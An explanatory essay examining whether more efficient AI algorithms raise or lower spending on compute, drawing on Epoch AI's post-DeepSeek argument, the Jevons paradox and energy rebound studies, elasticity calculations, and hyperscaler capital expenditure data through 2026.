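# Does more efficient AI lead to more spending on compute? The Jevons paradox as a forecasting rule

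## What did Epoch AI argue after DeepSeek, and where does the Jevons paradox come in?

AI developers regularly find methods that let a model reach the same performance with less computation. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. "Compute" refers to computation and the chips and data centres that supply it. Developers need compute both to train a model and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests. Compute spending is what companies pay to buy, build or rent compute.

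News that AI has become more efficient could be a reason to raise or lower a forecast of compute spending. Suppose a laboratory reports that it has matched a leading model with a tenth of the compute. If everyone kept building and using the same models as before, they would need far fewer chips, and the forecast should fall. But buyers may find many more uses for a cheaper model, and developers may use the savings to build a better one, in which case the forecast should rise.

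In early 2025, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on trends in AI, argued that more efficient algorithms would lead to more spending on compute. Forecasters could use this as a rule, but it depends heavily on AI still having valuable new uses to reach. Commentators usually discuss the question as the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist's argument about coal, though the essay's author thinks that comparison can mislead.

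### DeepSeek and the fall in chip shares

Epoch AI wrote the essay in response to a wave of commentary about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general language model. In January 2025 it released R1, which it made by training V3 further, through trial and reward, to write out its reasoning before answering. According to Epoch AI, V3 matched or beat Meta's large model Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute of comparable models. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million. It claimed that R1 was as effective as OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and Fortune (2025) noted reports that R1 had cost a fraction as much to develop.

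Running the models was cheap too. Developers charge for inference by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. According to the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025), DeepSeek was about to charge other firms less than a tenth of what the American developer Anthropic charged for its model Claude.

Technology shares fell around the world in the last week of January, and Nvidia, which makes most of the high-end chips used for AI, lost about 17% of its value. One explanation was that laboratories could now "do more with less" and would buy fewer chips. But Fortune described a fear that the US was losing its dominance in AI development, and the Kent Clark Center pointed to competition, because the share prices of the big technology companies reflected expectations of near-monopoly profits from AI. The fall in prices is therefore a poor measure of how many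 investors expected compute spending to drop.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, took the opposite view on 27 January. He wrote that the Jevons paradox had struck again, and that "As AI gets more efficient and accessible, we will see its use skyrocket." Two days later, Fortune (2025) quoted a note in which Bank of America's analysts also cited Jevons and said they expected businesses to adopt AI faster as chatbots and agents became smarter and cheaper. Both statements are about the use of AI, and use can soar while spending falls. If the price of an answer drops to a tenth and people ask for five times as many answers, the total bill halves. This was the Kent Clark Center's main objection. It argued that the paradox needs a very large response from buyers, and that the idea that demand for AI would grow that much was "at best, questionable".

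On 29 January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more detailed case for higher spending in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He was mainly defending American limits on chip sales to China, so he had to explain why DeepSeek had not made chips matter less. He starts by observing that models improve smoothly as developers spend more on training them. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. An idea that doubles efficiency halves these costs, so a model that solves 40% now costs $5 million and one that solves 60% costs $50 million. Amodei says that companies hardly ever keep the savings, because a smarter model is worth so much to them. Instead, he says, they put the whole gain into training better models and typically end up spending more than before, up to the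 limit of what they can afford.

Amodei also thought the public had misread the size of DeepSeek's achievement. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given ability was already falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out most of a year after Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Amodei judged V3 the weaker model and allowed a factor of two for the difference, so he estimated that a training cost about eight times lower than Sonnet's would have been "on trend". The $6 million covered only one training run. DeepSeek reportedly owned some 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion on Amodei's estimate, and used those not needed for V3 for research and other models. The $1 billion is more useful than the $6 million for forecasting compute spending, though Amodei warned that he could not be sure the report about the chips was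 accurate.

How unusual DeepSeek's saving was depends on which efficiency trend it is compared with. Epoch AI's essay uses a gain of about threefold a year for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training at the time. At that pace, a tenfold saving takes roughly two years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a gain of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, which would produce a tenfold saving in seven to ten months. Its author fitted a trend to the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each level of ability with the least training compute, and also counted improvements made after pretraining. The threefold estimate is based on older data, from 2012 to 2023, so the two estimates don't measure the same thing. On either estimate, a forecaster in January 2025 should already have been expecting large efficiency gains.

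Nadella and Amodei both ran companies that depended on investors continuing to fund data centres, which is a reason to look for evidence beyond what they say. Amodei at least explains how savings lead to more spending, whereas Nadella's post relies only on the analogy.

### Jevons on coal

William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question* in 1865, when many people in Britain feared that the country's coal would run out. Some experts expected more efficient engines to make the remaining coal last longer. Jevons answered that "the very contrary is the truth". James Watt's steam engine did the same work as Thomas Newcomen's earlier design with much less coal. That made steam power cheaper, so industries that had not used steam before adopted it, and the additional engines burned more coal than the improved design saved.

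Economists now treat this as the extreme case of a common pattern called the rebound effect. When efficiency makes a service cheaper, people use more of it, and the extra use reduces the saving. Economists measure the rebound as the percentage of the expected saving that is lost. Suppose a factory burns 100 tonnes of coal a year and installs an engine that needs half as much for the same work. The expected saving is 50 tonnes. If the owner responds to the cheaper power by running 50% more machinery, the factory burns 75 tonnes and the rebound is 50%. If the owner doubles the machinery, consumption returns to 100 tonnes and the rebound is 100%. Greater efficiency raises total consumption only when the rebound exceeds 100%. Energy economists call this backfire, and it is the only case that counts as a Jevons paradox.

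In one passage, Amodei describes developers putting the savings back into smarter models "for the same huge cost" they had already planned. On this scale, that is a rebound of exactly 100%, which would leave spending unchanged. He also makes the stronger claim that efficiency makes companies raise their budgets. For that to happen, the better return on each dollar must lead them to spend money on AI that they would otherwise have kept or spent elsewhere.

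The units also differ, because Jevons counted tonnes of coal and a forecaster of compute spending counts dollars. Since each generation of chips delivers more computation per dollar, the total amount of computation can rise steeply while spending stays flat.

### What studies of energy find

Evidence from energy markets varies with the scope of the study. The narrowest studies measure how much more people use a single appliance or fuel after efficiency improves, and they tend to find small effects. For example, people with efficient lights leave them on longer and lose 5 to 12% of the expected saving. Drivers of efficient cars travel somewhat more, but their total fuel use still usually falls in rich countries, where most people already drive about as much as they want to.

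Economy-wide studies also account for how households and firms use the money they save through efficiency. A household that spends less on heating may spend the difference on a flight, and a firm with lower energy costs may expand. The review *Energy Efficiency and Economy-wide Rebound Effects* concluded that, across a whole economy, the rebound may cancel over half of the energy that better efficiency should save. The studies it covered had broadly consistent results despite large differences in methods and assumptions. In *Why ‘rebound effects’ may cut energy savings in half*, Brockway and Sorrell (2021) explained what this means for climate policy, which often relies on efficiency to reduce energy use.

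A rebound of somewhat more than half is still partial, so energy use ends up lower than it would have been without the improvement. "Energy Emergence", a literature review whose findings the Breakthrough Institute's *FAQ* explains, concluded that rebound could wipe out much of the saving and "in some cases all" of it, but that outright backfire is "by no means the norm". The economist Harry Saunders went further in 1992. Building on work by Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes, he showed that in the standard theory of economic growth, under a wide range of assumptions, better energy efficiency raises total energy use because it makes energy cheaper relative to other inputs and makes the whole economy grow faster. His result comes from a model and depends on its assumptions, so it cannot settle how large the effect has been in practice.

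Epoch's essay says that most empirical studies in this literature find a rebound too weak to raise total energy consumption. That is a fair summary for single markets. It is also the more common finding for whole economies, but by a much smaller margin, and some economists reject it.

### The essay's argument

Matthew Barnett published the essay in *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI's weekly newsletter, a few weeks after R1's release. Epoch describes the newsletter's posts as shorter and more opinionated than its formal reports. It also warns that they give their authors' views, which Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse, so any argument attributed to Epoch here is Barnett's.

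In the Epoch AI essay, he argues that algorithmic progress is likely to increase spending on AI compute, both after adjusting for inflation and as a share of GDP. The second prediction is stronger, because if compute spending grew by 2% a year in an economy growing by 3%, it would rise but still shrink as a share of GDP. He is most confident about methods that also improve frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, because such methods make the largest training runs more rewarding. He counts most of DeepSeek's innovations among them.

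Barnett then declines to rely on the Jevons paradox, for two reasons. First, economists dispute whether it applies to modern energy markets at all, as the studies above show. Second, and more important in his view, no economic law makes greater efficiency raise consumption. He says more efficient water use has often gone together with higher total consumption, whereas better fuel economy in cars has tended simply to cut costs. Because results differ between markets, a forecaster who settled the debate about coal would still know little about AI.

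In his view, the outcome depends on whether buyers shift spending from other things to AI when AI gets cheaper, which he calls a question for data. He notes that investment in AI chips grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly. Investment has kept growing since. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. This record disproves the claim that efficiency must always reduce spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the growth. Investors may have been responding to better products that owed as much to larger budgets as to better methods.

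Barnett has good reason to base the forecast on more than past trends. Spending on ordinary computers also rose for decades as they became cheaper, but then fell back as a share of the economy after 2000. He attributes this to saturation, since a second mobile phone is of little use to someone who can only hold one at a time. To avoid the same decline, AI would have to open up a much larger market, which he suggests is human labour. American workers receive about 60% of GDP, while spending on all computing hardware was about 0.6% when he wrote. If AI could do everything workers do, he reasons, businesses would have reason to spend roughly as much on compute as they now spend on wages, a hundredfold increase even before counting economic growth.

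That figure describes a world with artificial general intelligence, and Barnett says nobody can guarantee that it will arrive soon. Automating remote work alone would be a smaller step. In his earlier Epoch AI essay, he estimated that people could do about 34% of American job tasks remotely. He calculated that automating those tasks would double the economy on his most conservative assumptions and multiply it more than tenfold on those he considered more likely. The conservative case complicates the later argument because it assumes that remote work is a poor substitute for other work. By the essay's own reasoning, remote work's share of GDP would then shrink as machines took it over, as farming's share did. AI could therefore greatly enlarge the economy without compute taking a larger share of spending.

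Barnett also says when he would be wrong. If deep learning, the technique behind current AI, is "hitting a wall" and systems stay at about the level of early 2025 chatbots, further algorithmic progress will mostly make chatbots cheaper to produce. Eventually, nearly everyone who wants a good chatbot will have one. Halving the compute needed to run it will then bring in few new users, so spending on compute will fall.

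## When does a more efficient algorithm raise total spending?

Suppose a company sells AI by the task, such as answering a question or checking a contract, and compute is its only cost. A new algorithm cuts the compute each task needs by a factor g. If chips cost the same as before and the company passes the whole saving on, the price of a task also falls by a factor g, and customers buy more tasks. Economists describe their response with the price elasticity of demand, written ε. It is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each 1% fall in price. If ε stays constant throughout the price cut, the number of tasks rises by a factor of g^ε. Each task now needs only 1/g as much compute, so spending on compute changes by a factor of

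g^ε ÷ g = g^(ε − 1)

Spending therefore rises if ε is above one and falls if it is below one. Here is the result for a threefold gain, about the yearly pace that Epoch AI's essay uses for pretraining:

| Price elasticity (ε) | Tasks bought, multiplied by | Compute spending, multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.16 | 0.72 |
| 1.1 | 3.35 | 1.12 |
| 1.5 | 5.20 | 1.73 |

At an elasticity of 0.7, customers buy more than twice as many tasks, but the company still spends 28% less on compute. It would have spent 67% less if buyers had not responded, so the rebound is 58%. Small differences in elasticity around one compound with repeated gains. After five yearly gains of this size, spending would be 1.7 times its starting level at an elasticity of 1.1 and a fifth of its starting level at 0.7.

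The assumption that customers get the whole saving matters a lot. If efficiency tripled and a company kept its price unchanged, it would sell the same number of tasks, buy a third of the compute and keep the difference as profit. If a ninefold gain in efficiency lowered the price only threefold, spending on compute would rise only if ε exceeded two. The assumption of fixed chip prices matters less for whether spending rises or falls. If buyers want more compute in total and chips are scarce, chip prices rise too, which adds to spending.

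### Substitution and the share of GDP

In the Epoch AI essay, Barnett states the condition in terms of the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers replace one thing with another when relative prices change. As AI gets cheaper, its share of buyers' budgets grows if σ is above one (AI is then a "gross substitute" for other goods) and shrinks if σ is below one (a "gross complement").

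Both conditions have the same threshold. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons’ Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, model buyers who divide their money between AI-made and human-made goods. If AI's share of the budget is s and σ is constant, a 1% fall in the price of AI raises that share by (σ − 1)(1 − s) percent. With a fixed total budget, spending on AI rises by the same percentage. By the definition of ε, a 1% price cut also raises spending by ε − 1 percent, so

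ε − 1 = (σ − 1)(1 − s)

If σ is 1.5 and AI takes 1% of the budget, ε is about 1.5. Once AI takes half the budget, ε is 1.25, because buyers have less spending left to shift. If AI is a poor substitute, with σ below one, its share of spending in this model tends towards zero as its price does.

Narayanan and Pace then let σ rise as models improve, reasoning that a more capable AI can replace more kinds of human work. A gain in quality can therefore move a market across the threshold when a price cut alone would not. With the values they suggest as rough starting guesses, σ would reach one after about 20 years, but that date means little because they start σ at zero, where AI could hardly replace human work.

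The identity also assumes a fixed budget, but economies grow. Barnett notes that when computing's share of American GDP fell after 2000, from a peak of about 1%, spending still grew modestly in absolute terms. How far growth can offset a falling share depends on how fast efficiency improves. If σ were 0.9 and AI's share were small, a single threefold gain would cut that share by about 10%. An economy growing at 2% a year would take five to six years to bring real spending back to its old level. If efficiency tripled every year, the economy would have to grow by almost 12% a year to keep real spending constant.

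### Better models as well as cheaper ones

The spending formula compares the same task before and after the gain, but developers often use a better algorithm to build a model that can do things the old one couldn't do at any price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of an efficiency gain in training: an access effect, where more developers can reach a given level of performance because it costs less, and a performance effect, where a given investment buys more performance. As an example of falling costs, the paper reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because hardware had become cheaper.

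Pilz and colleagues studied how quickly dangerous capabilities would spread, and their basic model holds each developer's investment constant. Barnett connects performance to spending by arguing that large runs become more lucrative, so developers pay for bigger ones.

A more efficient algorithm doesn't always raise total spending. In Amodei's illustration, each tenfold increase in training cost lets a model solve another 20% of important coding tasks. Doubling efficiency then adds about six percentage points at every budget, so going from $10 million to $100 million still adds 20 points. If every point is worth the same amount of money, the most profitable budget doesn't change, and the developer gets a better model for the same spending.

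The budget rises only if later improvements are worth more than earlier ones. Suppose a tenfold increase in effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) always raises a model's value by 58%. A developer maximising value minus cost would then spend 32% more after a threefold efficiency gain. If the tenfold increase instead raised the model's value 3.2-fold, the developer would triple its budget after the same efficiency gain. Narayanan and Pace quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying the value of linear increases in intelligence is "super-exponential", which would more than satisfy the condition. However, Altman was raising money on that belief, and he presented it as an observation without giving a measurement.

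A more efficient algorithm is less likely to raise total spending where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Further efficiency gains there mostly help smaller developers catch up. In trading or litigation, by contrast, being slightly better than a rival can be worth a lot, so leading developers may keep paying for small improvements.

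The access effect could move total spending in either direction. If ten companies each train a model for a tenth of what one company used to spend, the total is unchanged. But more competitors tend to push prices down towards costs, which makes customers more likely to receive the savings.

In Barnett's substitution effect, buyers shift money to AI services from other things, especially human labour, as those services become cheaper and better. This happens when σ exceeds one, and it can raise spending on inference, the running of finished models, even if training budgets do not grow.

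Barnett uses the performance and access effects to distinguish between kinds of efficiency news. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it contains many smaller networks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Barnett highlights three of its features: a more compact way to store information about earlier text, a way to spread work evenly among the experts, and a set of shared experts that process every token. He expects all three to improve performance even in training runs of unprecedented size.

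He contrasts them with distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, using about 3% of the training compute. Someone had to train BERT first, so distillation mainly widens access. It may even discourage spending at the frontier, since a developer has less reason to pay for an expensive model if rivals can quickly copy much of its ability.

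### Do the gains grow with scale?

Barnett's argument is strongest for methods that help more as training runs get larger. With such a method, the additional $90 million in Amodei's illustration would buy more than 20 points. The developer would then have a reason to spend more even if each point were worth the same.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this pattern in small language models. They compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They then removed four later improvements from the Transformer and found that these had helped by about the same factor at every size.

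Gundlach and colleagues extended the trends to the training budgets of 2023. They attributed 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the move to the Transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. The benefits of both changes grow with scale. But their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and Ho points out that the projection extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

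The evidence on mixture-of-experts models comes from larger runs and is closer to DeepSeek's case. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They found that the efficiency advantage over ordinary "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, grew with training compute. From the smaller runs, they predicted an advantage of more than sevenfold at 10^22 operations. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model matched the dense one with less than a seventh of the compute.

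Tian and colleagues also found that shared experts made only a minor difference, so their results support Barnett's view of the overall design more than his view of shared experts. Gundlach and colleagues assumed, based on earlier literature, that mixture-of-experts models gave a constant twofold gain. If Tian and colleagues' results hold more widely, that assumption understates how much efficiency gains depend on scale.

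*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also classes mixture-of-experts as a method that helps mainly at scale, but its experiments are weaker evidence. The team tested several simpler methods at two model sizes. Three that they expected to work at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. Those they expected to need scale made the smaller model worse and made roughly no difference to the larger one. This trend fits their classification, but they didn't test a model large enough for these methods to help. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), one of the team explains that they couldn't afford to test a full mixture-of-experts model.

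Other improvements may fade as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training. With each one carefully tuned, the best new optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as the standard one at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady speedup of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when researchers adjust the training settings correctly for each size. Neither result suggests that the speedup grows with model size.

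Better training data might also matter less at scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer designs 3.7-fold. They suspect that large models gain less from careful filtering because they have room to absorb lower-quality text. They also argue that new designs mainly made huge training runs possible, by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An experiment that measures only savings at small scale would not capture that benefit, which is the one most likely to raise spending.

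Released models show a similar division. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. Better methods mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute major developers needed to reach a modest score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold.

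This looks like a strong access effect and a weak performance effect. But Mertens and colleagues assume that general progress in methods multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale. If a method works better in larger runs, they may be attributing some of its benefit to compute.

Even a clear link between scale and efficiency would not show which one causes the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because their employers were already paying for large runs. If money or chips became scarce, researchers might look for methods that work well on small budgets instead. The performance effect would then weaken just when a forecaster was relying on it to sustain spending.

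The experiments support a performance effect for major changes in model design, including the kind DeepSeek used, but not for efficiency gains in general. The experiments also cover only pretraining. Patel and Han note that much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and the experiments don't measure how those gains change with scale.

### Could compute take labour's share of GDP?

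Barnett's forecast that compute's share of GDP could rise a hundredfold, from about 0.6% to labour's 60%, depends on the substitution effect. The possible rise is closer to 43-fold if it starts from the 1.4% that Epoch AI reports for computing infrastructure in early 2026, though the 0.6% and 1.4% figures may not cover exactly the same equipment.

The forecast requires AI to replace most labour, which is harder than automating many tasks. Suppose AI drafts a hospital's records and reads its scans for almost nothing, but patients still need nurses and surgeons. The hospital may spend its savings on more nurses and surgeons, and AI's share of its budget could shrink even as AI does more of the work. There is little sign of broad replacement so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's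 employment or productivity over the previous three years.

Even if AI replaced all workers, spending on AI might not match what workers earn now. A business that pays someone $60,000 a year would be willing to pay up to that amount for an AI that did the same job. But if several developers could supply it using $6,000 of compute, competition would push the price towards $6,000. At that price, spending on the work would fall by 90% if businesses bought the same amount, and they would have to buy ten times as much to keep spending level. Compute could therefore keep all of labour's share only if demand for the work had an elasticity of at least one, and the same condition would apply to every later efficiency gain.

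Barnett's figure is more plausible while chips are scarce, because businesses would bid against one another for them and could push the price of compute up towards the value of the labour it replaced. Chip makers' high profits would count as compute spending, since they are part of the price of a chip, but profits that AI developers keep would not.

Users currently seem to receive much of the value. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which Brynjolfsson and others asked people how much they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied that the benefit to users, beyond what they pay, is substantially larger than the companies' revenue.

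Suppose, as an invented example, that AI takes over half of all paid work, and that this half now costs 30% of GDP. If competition cuts the price of that work to a third, customers pay AI companies 10% of GDP. If those companies spend half of their revenue on compute, compute spending reaches 5% of GDP. That is about eight times the 0.6% Barnett started from, so spending still rises, as he forecast. But most of the money needed for a hundredfold increase goes instead to customers, developers' other costs and profits, and the people who still have jobs.

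Spending can also rise for a while before any of this happens. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI developers pay for their research and computing largely with outside investment, so their budgets depend more on what investors expect AI to earn than on the wages it has replaced so far.

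## Has spending risen as AI became more efficient?

Ordinary computers have a much longer record of falling costs than AI. The economist William Nordhaus found that the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, which means a dollar bought about 57% more computation each year on average. Barnett cites this work in the Epoch AI essay because cheaper hardware lowers the cost of using software, much as better algorithms do.

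Computing's share of American GDP rose from a negligible level in 1959 to a peak in 2000. In Barnett's terms, computing was a gross substitute for other goods until then and a gross complement afterwards. A forecaster in 1999 who extrapolated from the previous forty years would have wrongly expected the share to keep rising over the next two decades.

Barnett suggests saturation as one possible explanation for the decline in computing's share of the economy, and AI spending could also saturate. The peak came during the dot-com boom, so some of the spending may have been excessive. But if the crash were the only cause, the share would probably have recovered, and it was still below its peak when Barnett wrote 25 years later, which fits saturation better.

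Barnett says people kept finding new uses for conventional computing, but these didn't come fast enough or matter enough to make it a large part of the economy. His reply to the saturation objection therefore depends on AI doing people's jobs. Spending on computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, already above the 2000 peak if the two figures cover similar equipment, so AI seems to have ended the long plateau. It is unclear how long the rise will last, since computing's share was also at a record just before it began to fall.

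### Data centres in the 2010s

In *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (2020), Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues estimated that the world's data centres did about 6.5 times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010, but used only about 6% more energy. Newer servers did more work per watt, and operators ran several customers' programs on the same machine. They also moved work to large cloud data centres, which used less energy for cooling.

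These totals can't show whether there is a Jevons paradox in computing, though people sometimes cite them as evidence against one. Energy per unit of computing fell by about 84%. If none of the additional computing would have happened without that improvement, the rebound was about 107%, a slight backfire. If all of it would have happened anyway, because people were starting to stream video and store their files online, the rebound was zero, and efficiency saved more than five times the energy that data centres used in 2010.

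Energy use is also a poor guide to spending. Suppose a company replaces 1,000 old servers with 1,000 new ones that draw the same power and do six times the work. Its electricity use doesn't change, but it has paid for 1,000 new servers. Spending on compute could therefore have risen, fallen or stayed the same in the 2010s while energy use was flat.

### How fast has AI become more efficient?

The threefold yearly gain that Barnett uses comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Ho's survey for Epoch AI lists several later estimates. In 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimated threefold, while a paper Ho co-wrote estimated sixfold with its main method and 20-fold with another. Ho's best guess for all stages of training combined is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

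The estimates vary so much partly because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and because models soon score too highly on any one test for it to measure progress over many years. Ho also admits that his own work has a weakness, because he assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill argued that the true rate might therefore be as much as nine times slower. In a comparison that needs fewer assumptions, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b does far better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge, though OpenAI trained it with about as much compute. From this and similar models, Ho estimates a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

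Progress may have sped up in 2026. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The data cover 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. An analysis by the evaluation organisation METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), found that the logarithm of the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

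This does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. Loss also falls when a developer spends more compute on a model or trains it on better data. It also doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published his company's loss record on 4 December. That omission matters a great deal for the years before 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with little difference in loss, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. He also reports a concern, which he doubts, that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

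Even at the slowest of these estimated rates, a threefold gain per year, a developer could have matched the previous year's best model while cutting its training compute by two thirds. Instead, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's trend data. Five years of 3.5-fold growth multiplies the cost of a training run by more than 500.

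### Spending after DeepSeek

DeepSeek's models came out after the data in Barnett's essay, so the period since then is a fairer test of his forecast. The best available measure is capital expenditure (capex), which is what companies spend on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings. Charles Fitzgerald, who has tracked the capex of large cloud companies for a decade on his site Platformonomics, adds up the figures for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. His annual totals come from *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) and *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, and the companies' own forecasts for 2026 come from his *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

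| Year | Capex of the four companies | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $155 billion | |
| 2024 | $251 billion | +62% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +66% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $720–740 billion | +73% to +78% |

In the third quarter of 2026, the four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon and Google have told investors to expect higher spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars between them that year.

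Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* adds Oracle to the four companies. It uses their regulatory filings because each company defines capex differently when it talks to investors. Microsoft, for instance, counts equipment it has received but not yet paid for, while Alphabet, Google's parent, counts only cash payments. Using a common definition, Epoch AI found that the five companies' capex grew 72% a year from mid-2023 to the end of 2025. It came close to half a trillion dollars in 2025 and would reach $770 billion in 2026 if the trend continued. The four companies' lower forecast doesn't indicate a slowdown, since it leaves out Oracle.

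Not all of this money buys compute for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and only $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 went to its cloud business. Without Amazon's other spending, the four companies' total would have grown about 77% over the year instead of 84%. The figures also leave out some spending on data centres. Meta owns only a fifth of some projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and will pay rent on the buildings later.

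Epoch AI estimates that the large companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) also increased their share of the world's AI compute, from 63% in early 2024 to 71% by the end of 2025. Their holdings therefore grew about 7% a year faster than the world total, so a forecaster who applied their growth rate to the whole world would slightly overestimate global growth. None of these corrections is nearly large enough to turn the rise into a fall.

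A more serious difficulty is that companies had probably decided on much of their 2025 spending before DeepSeek released R1. In his 2025 retrospective, Fitzgerald points out that Google took more than a year after ChatGPT's release to speed up its building of infrastructure. Spending in 2026 is therefore better evidence, because by then companies had had time to cancel orders. They increased their spending faster instead.

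Microsoft did pull back for a while. It slowed construction, gave up data centre leases and told investors that its capex would grow more slowly, a warning it reversed a quarter later. But Fitzgerald dates the pullback to late 2024, when Microsoft was renegotiating its partnership with OpenAI. That was before DeepSeek released R1, which would rule out R1 as the cause.

### Did efficiency cause the rise?

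Anyone who predicted in January 2025 that spending on chips would soon fall was wrong. But the figures above are still consistent with efficiency restraining spending, because spending might have grown even faster without it. Barnett thinks the thousandfold rise in chip investment rules out a restraining effect, but that follows only if nothing else was pushing investment up.

Total capex alone doesn't show whether efficiency gains raised or lowered spending, because either effect is consistent with the same total. Suppose efficiency triples in a year, customers receive the whole saving, and spending rises by 75%, roughly what the four companies forecast for 2026. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.1, the spending formula implies that the efficiency gain alone raises spending by 12%, and other causes must have multiplied it by about 1.6. If the elasticity is 0.7, the gain alone cuts spending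 by 28%, and other causes must have multiplied it by about 2.4.

Besides better products and investors' expectations, competition has probably raised spending, because companies build when their rivals do. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for example, has said that he wants "industry-leading levels of compute".

Spending can also cause measured progress. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests why OpenAI's pretraining loss fell suddenly. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. In early 2026, gw writes, it fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research all at once and then trained on the much larger stock of chips it had built up. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it. If gw is right, earlier spending on chips caused part of the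 acceleration, and it would be a mistake to count all of it as an efficiency gain that will now drive spending.

Companies' plans give more direct evidence than spending totals do. In October 2026, Meta told investors that its AI agent Muse takes a lot of compute to run, but that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. It said this would make Muse profitable once its revenue had grown. In the same results, Meta raised the lower end of its capital spending forecast by $5 billion. It evidently doesn't see a tenfold gain as a reason to buy less compute. Its argument depends on the gain, since Muse would lose money without it. Meta had an incentive to reassure shareholders about its costs, but this is still a plausible example of expected efficiency making an investment worthwhile.

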